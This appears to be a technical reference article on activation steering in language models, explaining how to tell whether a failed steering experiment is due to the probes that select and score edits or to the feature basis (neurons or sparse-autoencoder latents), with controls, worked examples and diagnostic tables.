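# Separating probe error from featurization error when activation steering fails

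## Steering, probes and feature bases

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers inside the model while it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). Given the opening "I hate you because", their model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". After they added a single vector to its internal state, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

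Steering often works less well than that. The first parts of the procedure to suspect are the classifiers that researchers use to choose an edit and measure its result, and the units in which they describe the model's internal state.

### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which computes an update from them and adds it to them. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last token's final vector. Here, an activation means the vector at one layer and one token position. In GPT-2-XL, one of the models that Turner and colleagues steered, an activation has 1,600 entries.

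Information flows only forward along the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". No activation at the word "bar" can indicate whether it means a pub or a rod, because the words that determine this come later. Similarly, a sentence's sentiment may be readable at its last token and absent at its second, so it matters at which token one reads or edits activations.

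### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from activations. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), fitting it to the activations of one layer and leaving the model itself untouched. For the concept "positive sentiment", a linear probe consists of a weight vector w, as long as the activation x, and a single number b:

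logit = w · x + b

The dot product w · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The logit is the logarithm of the odds that the text is positive. A logit of 0 means even odds, and a logit of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels as high a probability as possible. The probe's accuracy is the share of examples it classifies correctly, preferably examples not used in training. A sentence has many tokens, so the experimenter needs a way to combine their scores. The baseline linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages w · x over all the tokens.

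High probe accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that this gap arises because researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe's accuracy does not depend on how the model then uses the activation.

### Neurons and latents

To edit an activation piece by piece, one needs to say what the pieces are. A feature basis is the set of units in which one describes and edits activations, and the method that produces it is a featurizer. The simplest choice is to leave the activation alone and treat each entry as a unit. This is the neuron basis. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, worked with 768 such neurons per word. (Other authors reserve "neuron" for units inside a layer's feed-forward network, which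 are different numbers.)

Individual neurons are hard to steer with because, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) explain in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, one neuron may mix several unrelated concepts and one concept may spread over many neurons. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

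If that is right, a better basis would consist of the directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has two parts:

encoder: z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer vector z, whose entries are called latents. The function σ (often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) helps keep most latents at zero. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own column of W_dec, called the latent's decoder direction, and sums the results to give x̂, an approximation of x. Training penalises both the squared distance between x and x̂ and the amount of activity in z. Training uses no concept labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each latent stands for.

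Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with up to 34 million latents on activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The SAE error term, e = x − x̂, is the difference between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, and on these figures it can be substantial. The latents did not simply duplicate individual neurons. In a random sample from the smallest autoencoder, 82 per cent of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

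Jørgensen and Hansen prefer to think of an autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. Each latent has encoder weights that detect something and a decoder direction that writes something back. These are different vectors, and a latent can detect positive sentences well even if its decoder direction doesn't make the output positive. They add that the dictionary is not guaranteed to be complete.

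### Two steering operations

The plainer operation adds a direction v to the activation, with a strength α:

x′ = x + αv

Turner and colleagues obtained v by subtracting the model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from those on "Love". In *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested several other sources of v, including the difference in means (the average activation over positive examples minus the average over negative ones) and the weight vector w of a linear probe.

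The other operation sets one latent to a multiple of its maximum activation. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, encode the activation, replace latent i by α times m_i (the largest value it reached on the training data), decode, and add the SAE error term back. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

x′ = x + (α m_i − z_i) d_i

where z_i is the latent's value before the edit and d_i its decoder direction. Setting a latent is therefore also a way of adding a direction, except that the amount depends on how active the latent already was. Mueller and colleagues used α = 5. Templeton and colleagues set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge.

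If an edit to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent omits the error term, it also deletes whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and this alone may change the output. Arad and colleagues' formula omits the error term and raises the latent from its current value, whereas Mueller and colleagues set the latent to a fixed value. Two papers that both report "SAE steering" may therefore have performed different operations. Steering a single neuron needs no error term, because the neuron basis reconstructs the activation exactly.

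### Making a sentence more positive

The experiment by Mueller and colleagues covers every step from labelled sentences to steered text. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar, so every label was known in advance. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled positive, and "The expert announces the parameters in recent days" is labelled neutral. One negative sentence describes a discredited theory rejecting inconclusive evidence.

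They ran such sentences through Pythia-70M, a small open model, and trained autoencoders on the activations of its middle layer. They then chose the latent whose activation had the highest correlation with the label "positive", set it to five times its maximum, and ran the remaining layers. At the final layer, a separate probe gave a logit for positive sentiment with and without the edit. The measured effect is the difference between the two logits, which is a change in log-odds.

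One can also compare the steered and unsteered text directly. In one of their samples, the prompt was "It has been found that". The unsteered model fell into a loop about "the one who is the one", and steering towards positive sentiment produced a loop about "the most important part of the process", which is perhaps slightly more positive. Someone who read only the steered text would probably have blamed the steering for the repetition, although the model also repeated itself without steering.

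### Selecting and scoring

Such an experiment can use probes at two points. The experimenter uses a selecting probe to choose the feature, neuron or direction to steer, for instance by ranking neurons by the size of their weights in the probe or by using w itself as the direction. A scoring probe measures whether steering changed the concept. Selection doesn't require a trained probe, so the general term is a selection rule. The rule in the sentiment example was a correlation, which is close to testing each latent as a one-input probe. Jørgensen and Hansen do this explicitly by turning each latent into a classifier, based on how often it fires in a text, and comparing its predictions with labels.

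*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a concept can be decoded from an activation, which is a question about association, from how the output changes when someone edits the activation. A probe used for scoring only has to recognise the concept, but it has to do so on edited activations that may look unlike its training data. A probe used to select a unit has to find one that affects the output, and its training provides evidence only of association.

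Using one probe for both jobs is circular, and in the simplest case the arithmetic shows it. Suppose a researcher steers by adding αw and then scores the result at the same layer with the same probe. The new logit is

w · (x + αw) + b = (w · x + b) + α‖w‖²

The last term, α times the squared length of w, is positive whenever α is, so the score must go up. It would go up even if the probe were trained on shuffled labels or the model's output text didn't change.

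Scoring at a later layer removes the guarantee, but selection and scoring still share the same mistakes. If most of the positive training sentences were about science, the probe may have learned to detect science instead of sentiment. It would then select a science latent and score scientific output as positive. A scoring probe trained on sentences in which topic and sentiment vary independently would expose the error. Mueller and colleagues trained theirs on such data.

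Antverg and Belinkov made the same complaint about studies that rank neurons with a probe and then grade the ranking with that probe, because a high grade may reflect a good ranking or merely a strong classifier. Using separate probes is not quite enough, because the data should be separate too. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) warns against "double dipping", the use of one dataset both to select something and to analyse the selection. Among thousands of latents, the one that correlates best with a label on a given sample probably ranks first partly by chance, and new sentences are needed to measure how much of its lead is due to chance.

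### What failure can look like

Steering may have no effect on the target concept, change other concepts along with it or instead of it, or break the text. Arad and colleagues give examples of no effect and of broken text, using the prompt "She saw a". Steering with a latent that responds to the word "primary" had no visible effect at low strength and produced "school" over and over at high strength. Steering with a latent for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair at a well-chosen strength, but only "hair hair hair" at a higher one.

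Unwanted changes to other concepts are harder to spot, because the text may read well. Mueller and colleagues trained one autoencoder on sentences in which positive sentiment and the science domain always occurred together. When they used it to steer Pythia-70M towards positive sentiment, the model generated text about a "high-fidelity material in the air-conditioning system".

A single score can hide which of these has happened. In AxBench, a language model rates each output from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. None of the ratings would show that an attempt to make a sentence more positive had also changed it to the past tense.

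Some steering failures have little to do with the probe or the feature basis. Wu and colleagues found that raising the steering strength made responses less relevant to the instruction for every method whose strength they varied. The layer also matters. In GPT-2-XL, a vector that Turner and colleagues built to make the model talk about weddings worked best at layer 6 and less well at later layers.

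### Probe error and featurization error

Probe error is a steering failure that occurs when the probe used to select a unit picks the wrong one, or when the probe used to score the result scores it incorrectly. Featurization error is a steering failure that occurs when the feature basis contains no unit, or small set of units, that changes only the target concept. Both terms were coined for this reference.

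Choosing a bad unit from a basis that also contains a good one is a borderline case, but it counts as probe error whatever the selection rule was. Choosing a better latent would fix the problem without changing the autoencoder, even though a poor score for "SAE steering" makes the autoencoder look defective. Similarly, if three latents together shift sentiment and nothing else, steering only one of them is also probe error.

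The distinction affects how to read published results. On AxBench, Wu and colleagues measured an average score of 0.165 for autoencoders and 0.894 for prompting the model, and concluded that autoencoders were not competitive. Jørgensen and Hansen later used labelled data to select and label latents, and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but not to its score for prompting. So the autoencoders already contained some latents that were good for steering. It is less clear how many, because Jørgensen and Hansen steered only towards concepts for which their procedure had found a well-matched latent, whereas Wu and colleagues used a list of concepts fixed beforehand.

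When steering fails, finding one latent that works is enough to show that the failure came from a bad choice of latent. Featurization error is harder to establish because it implies that no unit in the basis, and no small combination of units, would work. Mueller and colleagues attributed their failure to the features rather than the probes, so their conclusion requires this broader evidence.

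## Designing the experiment so that one part changes at a time

A steering experiment has six parts, which a researcher chooses in roughly this order: the labels, the selection rule, the feature basis, the edit (its strength, layer and token position), the model, and the score. A fault in any of them can bring the final number close to zero, so a single failed run isn't enough to tell whether the probe or the basis caused the failure. To find out, a researcher can change one part at a time while keeping the others fixed, and add a few control runs to expose faults in the fixed parts.

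### How each fault shows up

Faulty labels affect every later step. If topic and sentiment coincide in the training sentences, changing the selection rule or the basis may not help. The typical sign of this problem is that every combination of rule and basis moves the same unwanted concept.

A faulty selection rule picks a weak unit even though the basis contains a stronger one. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that their statistical test ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose the example after seeing their full results, so it illustrates the fault but doesn't show how common it is.

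If the basis is causing the failure, a better selection rule doesn't help. A researcher who tests only one basis can't distinguish a bad basis from a series of bad selection rules, and so must test a second one.

Faults in the edit are easy to mistake for probe error or featurization error. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B that were more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. Billa also tried to steer prompts about London towards Paris. This had no effect at layer 13, the middle of the model, but at layer 22 the prompt "Big Ben is located in" continued with "the heart of Paris, France". Someone who had tried only layer 13 would have seen an accurate probe and a failed edit, and might well have blamed the direction.

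The model may not use the concept as the researcher supposes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for a "carry the one" variable in models doing two-digit addition, as part of *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods. Every featurizer they tried performed at chance on Gemma-2 and only slightly better on Llama-3.1. One of their explanations is that these models have no such variable, in which case no probe or basis could have found it.

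When a score is faulty, it usually disagrees with another score of the same edit. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering directions from multiple-choice prompts in which A, B and C stood for taboo, normal and expected behaviour. On prompts of the same kind, steering moved the model towards the target concept by 4.63 units of log-likelihood. They then made A stand for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal", and applied the same edit. The model still moved towards the target's old letter, by 3.00 units, but its preference for the target concept changed by −0.33, so the edit had mostly been steering towards a letter.

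### Crossing selection rules with bases

The crossed design pairs every selection rule with every basis and scores each pairing in at least two ways. With two rules and two bases, this means running four edits. The scores might come from an independent probe at the final layer and from a judge who reads the generated text. Both scores can use the same steered runs, so adding the second takes little extra work.

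Everything else has to stay the same, including the labelled sentences, the layer, the token position and the number of units edited. Strength is harder to match, because five times a latent's maximum and five times a neuron's maximum may be edits of very different lengths. One solution is to give all four edits the same length, so that only their directions differ. Another is to find the best strength for each pairing on validation sentences and then keep it fixed, which compares the pairings at their best.

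Freezing the layer and strength before testing on new data can expose failures that results on the tuning data would hide. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose a layer and strength for each of seven behaviours in four models, allowing a loss of at most one percentage point on any of three capability benchmarks. On new data, only 37.5 per cent of the chosen non-zero settings still shifted the behaviour and stayed within that limit. When the allowed loss was three points, the share was 72.7 per cent.

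Published experiments tend to cover only part of this design. Mueller and colleagues come closest, having steered latents from several kinds of autoencoder and selected them once by correlation and once by gradient. Antverg and Belinkov tested combinations of probes and neuron rankings, but in a single basis. *MIB* used the same selection method for neurons, principal components and SAE latents.

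Here is a worked example with invented numbers. Each entry is the shift in the log-odds of the target concept.

| Basis | Chosen by correlation | Chosen by gradient | Gain from gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| SAE latents | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Gain from SAE | 0.2 | 1.3 | |

The average effect of a factor is the mean of its gains, and the interaction is the difference between them:

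average effect of selection = (0.1 + 1.2) / 2 = 0.65

average effect of basis = (0.2 + 1.3) / 2 = 0.75

interaction = 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1

If the two improvements simply added up, changing both would give 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5. The invented result is 1.6, so the interaction is 1.1. Starting from even odds, an effect of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62, and an effect of 1.6 gives 0.83.

The average gains, 0.75 for the basis and 0.65 for the selection rule, make the basis look slightly more important, but no single change in the table produces a gain near either average. Suppose one researcher starts with neurons and correlation, then changes the rule first and the basis second. The rule seems to contribute 0.1 and the basis 1.3. A colleague who makes the same two changes in the opposite order finds 0.2 for the basis and 1.2 for the rule, so the two would blame different parts even though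 they have the same data.

The diagnosis depends on which experiment failed. If it used SAE latents chosen by correlation, a better selection rule would have made steering work, so the failure is probe error. If it used neurons chosen by gradient, changing the basis would have made steering work, which points towards featurization error (though there are other ways to choose neurons besides these two rules). If it used neurons chosen by correlation, changing only the rule or only the basis wouldn't have helped much, so the failure shouldn't be attributed to just one type of error.

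Interactions are also harder to measure than average effects. If each of the four entries has an independent standard error of 0.1, each average effect has a standard error of 0.1 and the interaction one of 0.2. Testing all four pairings on the same sentences and comparing them sentence by sentence usually reduces this noise. It is also worth recomputing the interaction in probabilities, since a small one can vanish when the scale changes. (This one doesn't.)

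The second score can change the conclusion. Suppose the hypothetical edit with the 1.6 shift also raised the log-odds of the science domain by 1.5. It would then have the best target score but poor selectivity. In a milder case, Mueller and colleagues found that latents chosen by gradient generally produced much larger shifts than latents chosen by correlation, with slightly lower selectivity.

### Controls

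Adding back the SAE error term rules out a shift caused by poor reconstruction, which matters especially when comparing autoencoders. Mueller and colleagues trained one type on Gemma-2-2B that explained about 78 per cent of the variance in the activations, and another that explained almost 99 per cent. Without the error term, comparing the two would mix the quality of their latents with the quality of their reconstructions.

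A reconstruction-only pass measures that damage. The researcher encodes and decodes the activation without editing any latent, omits the error term, and scores the output. Any shift from the unsteered output comes from the autoencoder. Repeating the pass with the error term restored should reproduce the unsteered output up to rounding, so a larger difference suggests a mistake in the code. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines whether SAE reconstruction, among other operations, moves activations away from their natural values.

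Steering along random directions of equal norm tests whether any push of that size would have had the same effect. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to use SAE latents to stop three models from revealing names, patient IDs, phone numbers and email addresses learned from synthetic clinical notes. In 17 of the 36 combinations of model, layer and type of information they tested, the edit lowered the log-probability of the private text by at least 0.3, which on its own would suggest success. Only one of those 17 also made the text rank clearly lower among the model's predictions and had at least five times the effect of random directions on both measures. At layer 20 of Gemma, random directions had larger effects on log-probability than the chosen latents for all four types of information.

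A random direction drawn uniformly from all possible directions is an easy control to beat, because it will probably point somewhere that real activations seldom vary, and the model may largely ignore it. Lee and colleagues therefore also drew decoder directions at random from the same autoencoder. At layer 8 of Llama, the latent chosen for names easily beat the uniform directions and would have looked like a good choice if they had been the only control, but 14 of 20 random decoder directions beat it.

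A random direction can also affect the output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steers stories towards or away from social events, and its random direction reduced the number of social events relative to other kinds. It is therefore fairer to compare the chosen edit's effect with those of several random edits than with zero. Raj added two stricter controls: directions built by the same method from shuffled labels, and directions matched to the real ones by how much they disturb unrelated output. The real directions clearly outperformed both.

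A strength sweep rules out the possibility that the researcher merely steered too weakly or too strongly. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, swept a Qwen latent that seemed to represent the disclaimers an AI makes about itself. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the answers to questions about identity contained a disclaimer. Amplifying the latent to a strength of 500 replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at 1,000 no disclaimers remained. Testing only at 1,000 would have suggested that the latent suppresses disclaimers.

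A sweep also needs a good check for broken text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen identified settings where standard detectors of loops and abnormal length found no breakdown, although the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Some latents may not reach the required effect within the tested range, as happened with 46 per cent of them in one Gemma-2 condition in *Look Before You Steer* (2026). "Not reached by strength 10" is a more accurate entry for such a latent than "cannot steer".

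A positive control is a concept that the researcher already knows how to steer in the same model with the same code. If it fails too, the code or the edit is probably at fault. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, used output format as their positive control. When asked for JSON (a structured data format), Gemma 2-2B-it always wrapped it in markers that display text as code. Adding one direction at layers 20 to 25 had no effect below a strength of 2.5 and removed the markers every time above 3.5, while none of 100 random directions of equal norm removed them. When the same group then failed to steer hallucination well, a broken intervention was unlikely to be the cause. But the positive control doesn't show that those layers are the right ones for steering hallucination, which may depend on earlier processing than format does.

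### Replacing the whole activation

One can test the place of the edit without any selection rule or basis. Run the model on a donor sentence that has the concept and save the activation at the chosen layer and token. Then run it on a recipient sentence that lacks the concept, overwrite the activation at the same place with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run:

x′_recipient = x_donor

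Swapping in the donor's activation is a form of activation patching, used here to estimate the most that steering at a given layer and token could achieve. The donor's activation contains everything the model has computed about the concept at that location, in whatever form. If the swap changes nothing, a better probe or basis is unlikely to help, and the choice of layer or token is the more likely problem.

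Galeone and colleagues transplanted activations from runs that produced clean JSON into runs that would have added the markers. When they did this at layers 20 to 25, the markers disappeared in all 10 cases. The choice of layer can make a large difference. In a multiple-choice task in *MIB*, swapping Gemma-2's whole activation changed the answer as predicted in 100 per cent of cases at the best layer, but in only 61 per cent on average across all layers.

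When replacing a whole activation succeeds, the result is also a benchmark for smaller edits. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a model to track a hidden state through a sequence of moves. Editing only 16 dimensions made the model continue from the altered state in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another. Replacing the whole activation with the average one for the new state worked no better, so the 16 dimensions already captured the effect available at that point in the model.

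A failed replacement is informative only if the donor and recipient differ at or before the chosen token. Lee and colleagues wanted to edit the token just before the private information, but their paired texts were identical up to that point, so the activations there were also identical and swapping them could have no effect.

The relevant information may also be spread over several places. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct decides which of two numbers is larger. Replacing the output of a single attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) had almost no effect unless they also restored part of the activation that output is added to. Replacing several tokens or layers together is therefore worth trying before ruling out a location.

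Narrower replacements can outperform whole-activation replacement, so Hindupur and colleagues treat this ceiling as a reference rather than a strict upper limit. Replacing the whole activation also transfers unwanted content. In one of their examples, the donor compared 55 with 70 and the recipient compared 55 with 33. A clean transfer of "the second number is larger" would have made the model answer 33, but it answered 30, apparently mixing in a digit from the donor's 70.

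Steering can succeed where replacement fails. Shih and colleagues studied two tasks on which steering worked well: changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. Replacing the final token's activation at one layer achieved less than 2 per cent of the effect of replacing it at that layer and all later ones. Steering at the same single layer achieved 54 per cent in Qwen and 82 per cent in Llama, but the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the activations. So a failed replacement shows that a natural activation at that place is not enough to change the output, though an unnaturally large push may still change it. Such a success would be poor evidence that the model normally represents the concept there.

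A successful replacement can also mislead. After the last layer, the next-token probabilities depend only on the final token's activation, so replacing that activation copies the donor's prediction regardless of the concept being tested. Success that close to the output is not evidence of where the model computes the concept.

### From results to causes

The table below applies when the researcher has run the crossed design with all the controls. It is best read from the top down, because faults in the upper rows can produce the patterns in the lower ones.

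| Pattern of results | Most likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The positive control fails too | Faulty code or edit | Check the layer index, token position and sign of the edit |
| The reconstruction-only pass produces the same shift | Information lost by the autoencoder | Add back the error term and rerun |
| Random directions of equal norm work as well as the chosen unit | Size of the edit, not its direction | Lower the strength and compare with random decoder directions |
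| The effect appears only when the text breaks, or reverses as strength rises | Wrong strength | Report the whole sweep and read the outputs |
| One score moves and an independent one does not | Probe error in scoring, or a score that rewards something else | Test the scoring probe on edited activations and change the answer format |
| Every pairing moves the same unwanted concept | Confounded labels, or a model that links the two concepts | Relabel with sentences in which the concepts vary independently |
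| Whole-activation replacement and all small edits fail | Wrong layer or token, or a concept the model does not use | Replace several layers and tokens together |
| Replacement fails but a very large steering vector works | A push outside the natural range | Do not infer that the model represents the concept there |
| Replacement works, and one rule succeeds where another fails in the same basis | Probe error in selection | Keep the basis and change the rule |
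| Replacement works, and every rule fails in one basis but not in another | Featurization error, provisionally | Try small sets of units and more rules in the failing basis |
| Only one pairing of rule and basis works | Interaction between selection and basis | Report all four results and blame neither part alone |

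## Checking the probe that scores the result

A scoring probe can report an effect that steering didn't have, or miss one that it did. Suppose that a probe for positive sentiment also gives some weight to the science domain:

logit = 2 × sentiment + 1 × science

Each concept has a value from −1 (absent) to 1 (present). An edit that moves science from −1 to 1 and leaves sentiment alone raises the logit by 2, so it looks like a success. If an edit raises sentiment by 1 but also lowers science by 2, the logit doesn't change and the edit looks like a failure.

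A probe may also have memorised its training examples, or it may share weights or data with the probe that selected the edit. The steered activations it scores may also be unlike any in its training data. No single check catches all of these faults, so it makes sense to run several, starting with the easiest to run.

### Testing every probe on every concept

To build an accuracy matrix, a researcher trains one probe per concept, runs all of them on the same test sentences, and compares each probe's predictions with the labels for each concept. Here is an invented example with three concepts, each of which has two equally common values:

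| Probe | Sentiment labels | Domain labels | Tense labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Domain | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Tense | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

A good probe scores close to 1 on its own concept and close to 0.5, which is chance, on the others. The sentiment probe in the table matches the domain labels 68 per cent of the time, so a rise in its score may reflect an increase in science content instead. Mueller and colleagues published matrices like this one for their four concepts.

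The concepts have to vary independently in the test sentences. If 90 per cent of the positive sentences were about science and 90 per cent of the others were not, even a perfect sentiment probe would agree with the domain labels 90 per cent of the time.

The matrix can also miss a probe whose logit depends on a second concept. For example, a probe with the logit 2 × sentiment + 1 × science would pass. On sentences where each concept is either −1 or 1, the sign of the logit always matches sentiment, so the probe scores 1.00 on sentiment and 0.50 on domain. But steering studies often measure the change in the logit, and flipping science alone changes it by 2, half as much as flipping sentiment. In general, a probe that is 96 per cent accurate on its own concept can score at most 0.54 on another balanced, independent one, because only errors on its own concept can raise the other score above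 0.50. This dependence is visible in a second matrix, whose entries are the average change in each probe's logit when one concept changes and the others stay the same.

### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for memorisation. They applied it to part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word with a tag such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. Control-task selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

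On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes look equally good on the real labels alone. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, did not reliably raise selectivity.

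The random labels have to match the shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate successful from failed hidden states. The success rate depends on a state's position, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed their shuffled-label versions. The average margin in AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

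Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object to control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in a control task. The best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, so the task is a poor imitation of a linguistic one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), replacing the trained language model with a random one substantially lowered control accuracy for all three probing methods. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, and low selectivity is not always caused by the probe.

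High selectivity can also mislead when the labels are confounded. A "sentiment" probe that actually detects science would have high selectivity, because science is easy to read from the activations and random labels are not. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the target property, which is too strong a conclusion in such cases.

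### Separate data and decorrelated labels

To avoid the circularity described earlier, a scoring probe needs its own weights and training sentences. But using separate sentences doesn't remove a correlation found throughout the dataset, since both probes' training sentences will contain it.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use a correlated concept even when the target concept alone allows 100 per cent accuracy. They assumed ideal conditions, in which separate parts of the activation encode the two concepts, and a probe that maximises its margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples. If the other concept matches the target label in those nearest examples, tilting the boundary towards it widens the margin. The probe therefore gives the other concept some weight, although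 this doesn't improve its accuracy.

An accuracy matrix can miss this kind of probe, and a correlation among a few difficult examples is enough to produce it. The remedy is to train the scoring probe on sentences in which the concepts vary independently. The difficult examples will then usually include both values of the other concept, so tilting the probe toward that concept helps with some of them but hurts with others. Researchers who generate sentences from a grammar can balance them from the start. With natural text, they usually discard sentences until the correlation disappears, which works only for labeled concepts.

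### A second score from the generated text

A probe can pass all of these checks and still give no evidence that the output changed. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, provide an example. They trained a linear probe at each layer, scaled its weight vector to length 1 to get a steering direction, and calculated the smallest strength at which the same probe would give a probability of 0.9999:

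α = (9.21 − current logit) / ‖w‖

Here 9.21 is the logit for a probability of 0.9999. If the current logit is −1 and the weight vector has length 0.5, the strength is 10.21 / 0.5, or about 20. To steer away from a concept, they aimed for a probability of 0.0001. They counted a case as a success if the probe reached its target, which the formula guarantees whatever the model goes on to write. They therefore reported a success rate of 1.000 for all eight combinations of dataset and direction.

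The sample output for steering towards hate speech was "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." Even at the best layer, the hate-speech probes classified only 74 to 79 per cent of test examples correctly, depending on the model, which is far less accurate than a probability of 0.9999 suggests. About 35 per cent of the cases in that run needed no edit because the probe already gave a probability of at least 0.9999, and these also counted as successes.

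Gao, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the probe's target doesn't guarantee good text. They therefore ran a second test, in which a language model judged continuations of neutral film-review prompts without being told which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average strength of the target sentiment rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with it. A rival method that set its steering strengths by the same rule reached 2.14. These averages cover the 160 of 300 cases in which every method produced valid text. Steering changed the sentiment, but much less than a 100 per cent success rate would suggest.

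### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, combined several of these precautions into one method. They score an edit with validation probes trained separately from the probes that guide the edit. Each validation probe takes the edited activation as input and returns a probability for every value of its concept.

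The method compares these probabilities by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Completeness measures how close the target concept came to its intended value. If P is the probe's reading after the edit and P* puts all the probability on the intended value, then

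completeness = 1 − δ(P, P*)

Some edits aim to erase a concept instead of changing its value. For these, P* is uniform over the concept's k values, and the distance is multiplied by k/(k − 1) so that the score still runs from 0 to 1.

Intervention selectivity measures how little an untargeted concept changed. If Q is the reading before the edit and Q′ the reading after it, then

selectivity = 1 − δ(Q′, Q) / m, where m = max(1 − min Q, max Q)

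The divisor m is the largest shift possible from that starting point. With several untargeted concepts, selectivity is the average across them. Canby and colleagues and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) both note that this measure shares only its name with control-task selectivity.

The scores for completeness and selectivity are averages over the test examples, and reliability is their harmonic mean:

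reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose that after an edit the probe assigns a probability of 0.8 to the intended value of the target concept, while its output for an untargeted concept has moved from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3). The target output is (0.8, 0.2) and the goal is (1, 0), so the distance between them is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2 and completeness is 1 − 0.2 = 0.80. The output for the untargeted concept also moved by 0.2. Dividing that by max(1 − 0.1, 0.9) = 0.9 gives a selectivity of 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78. Reliability is 0.79.

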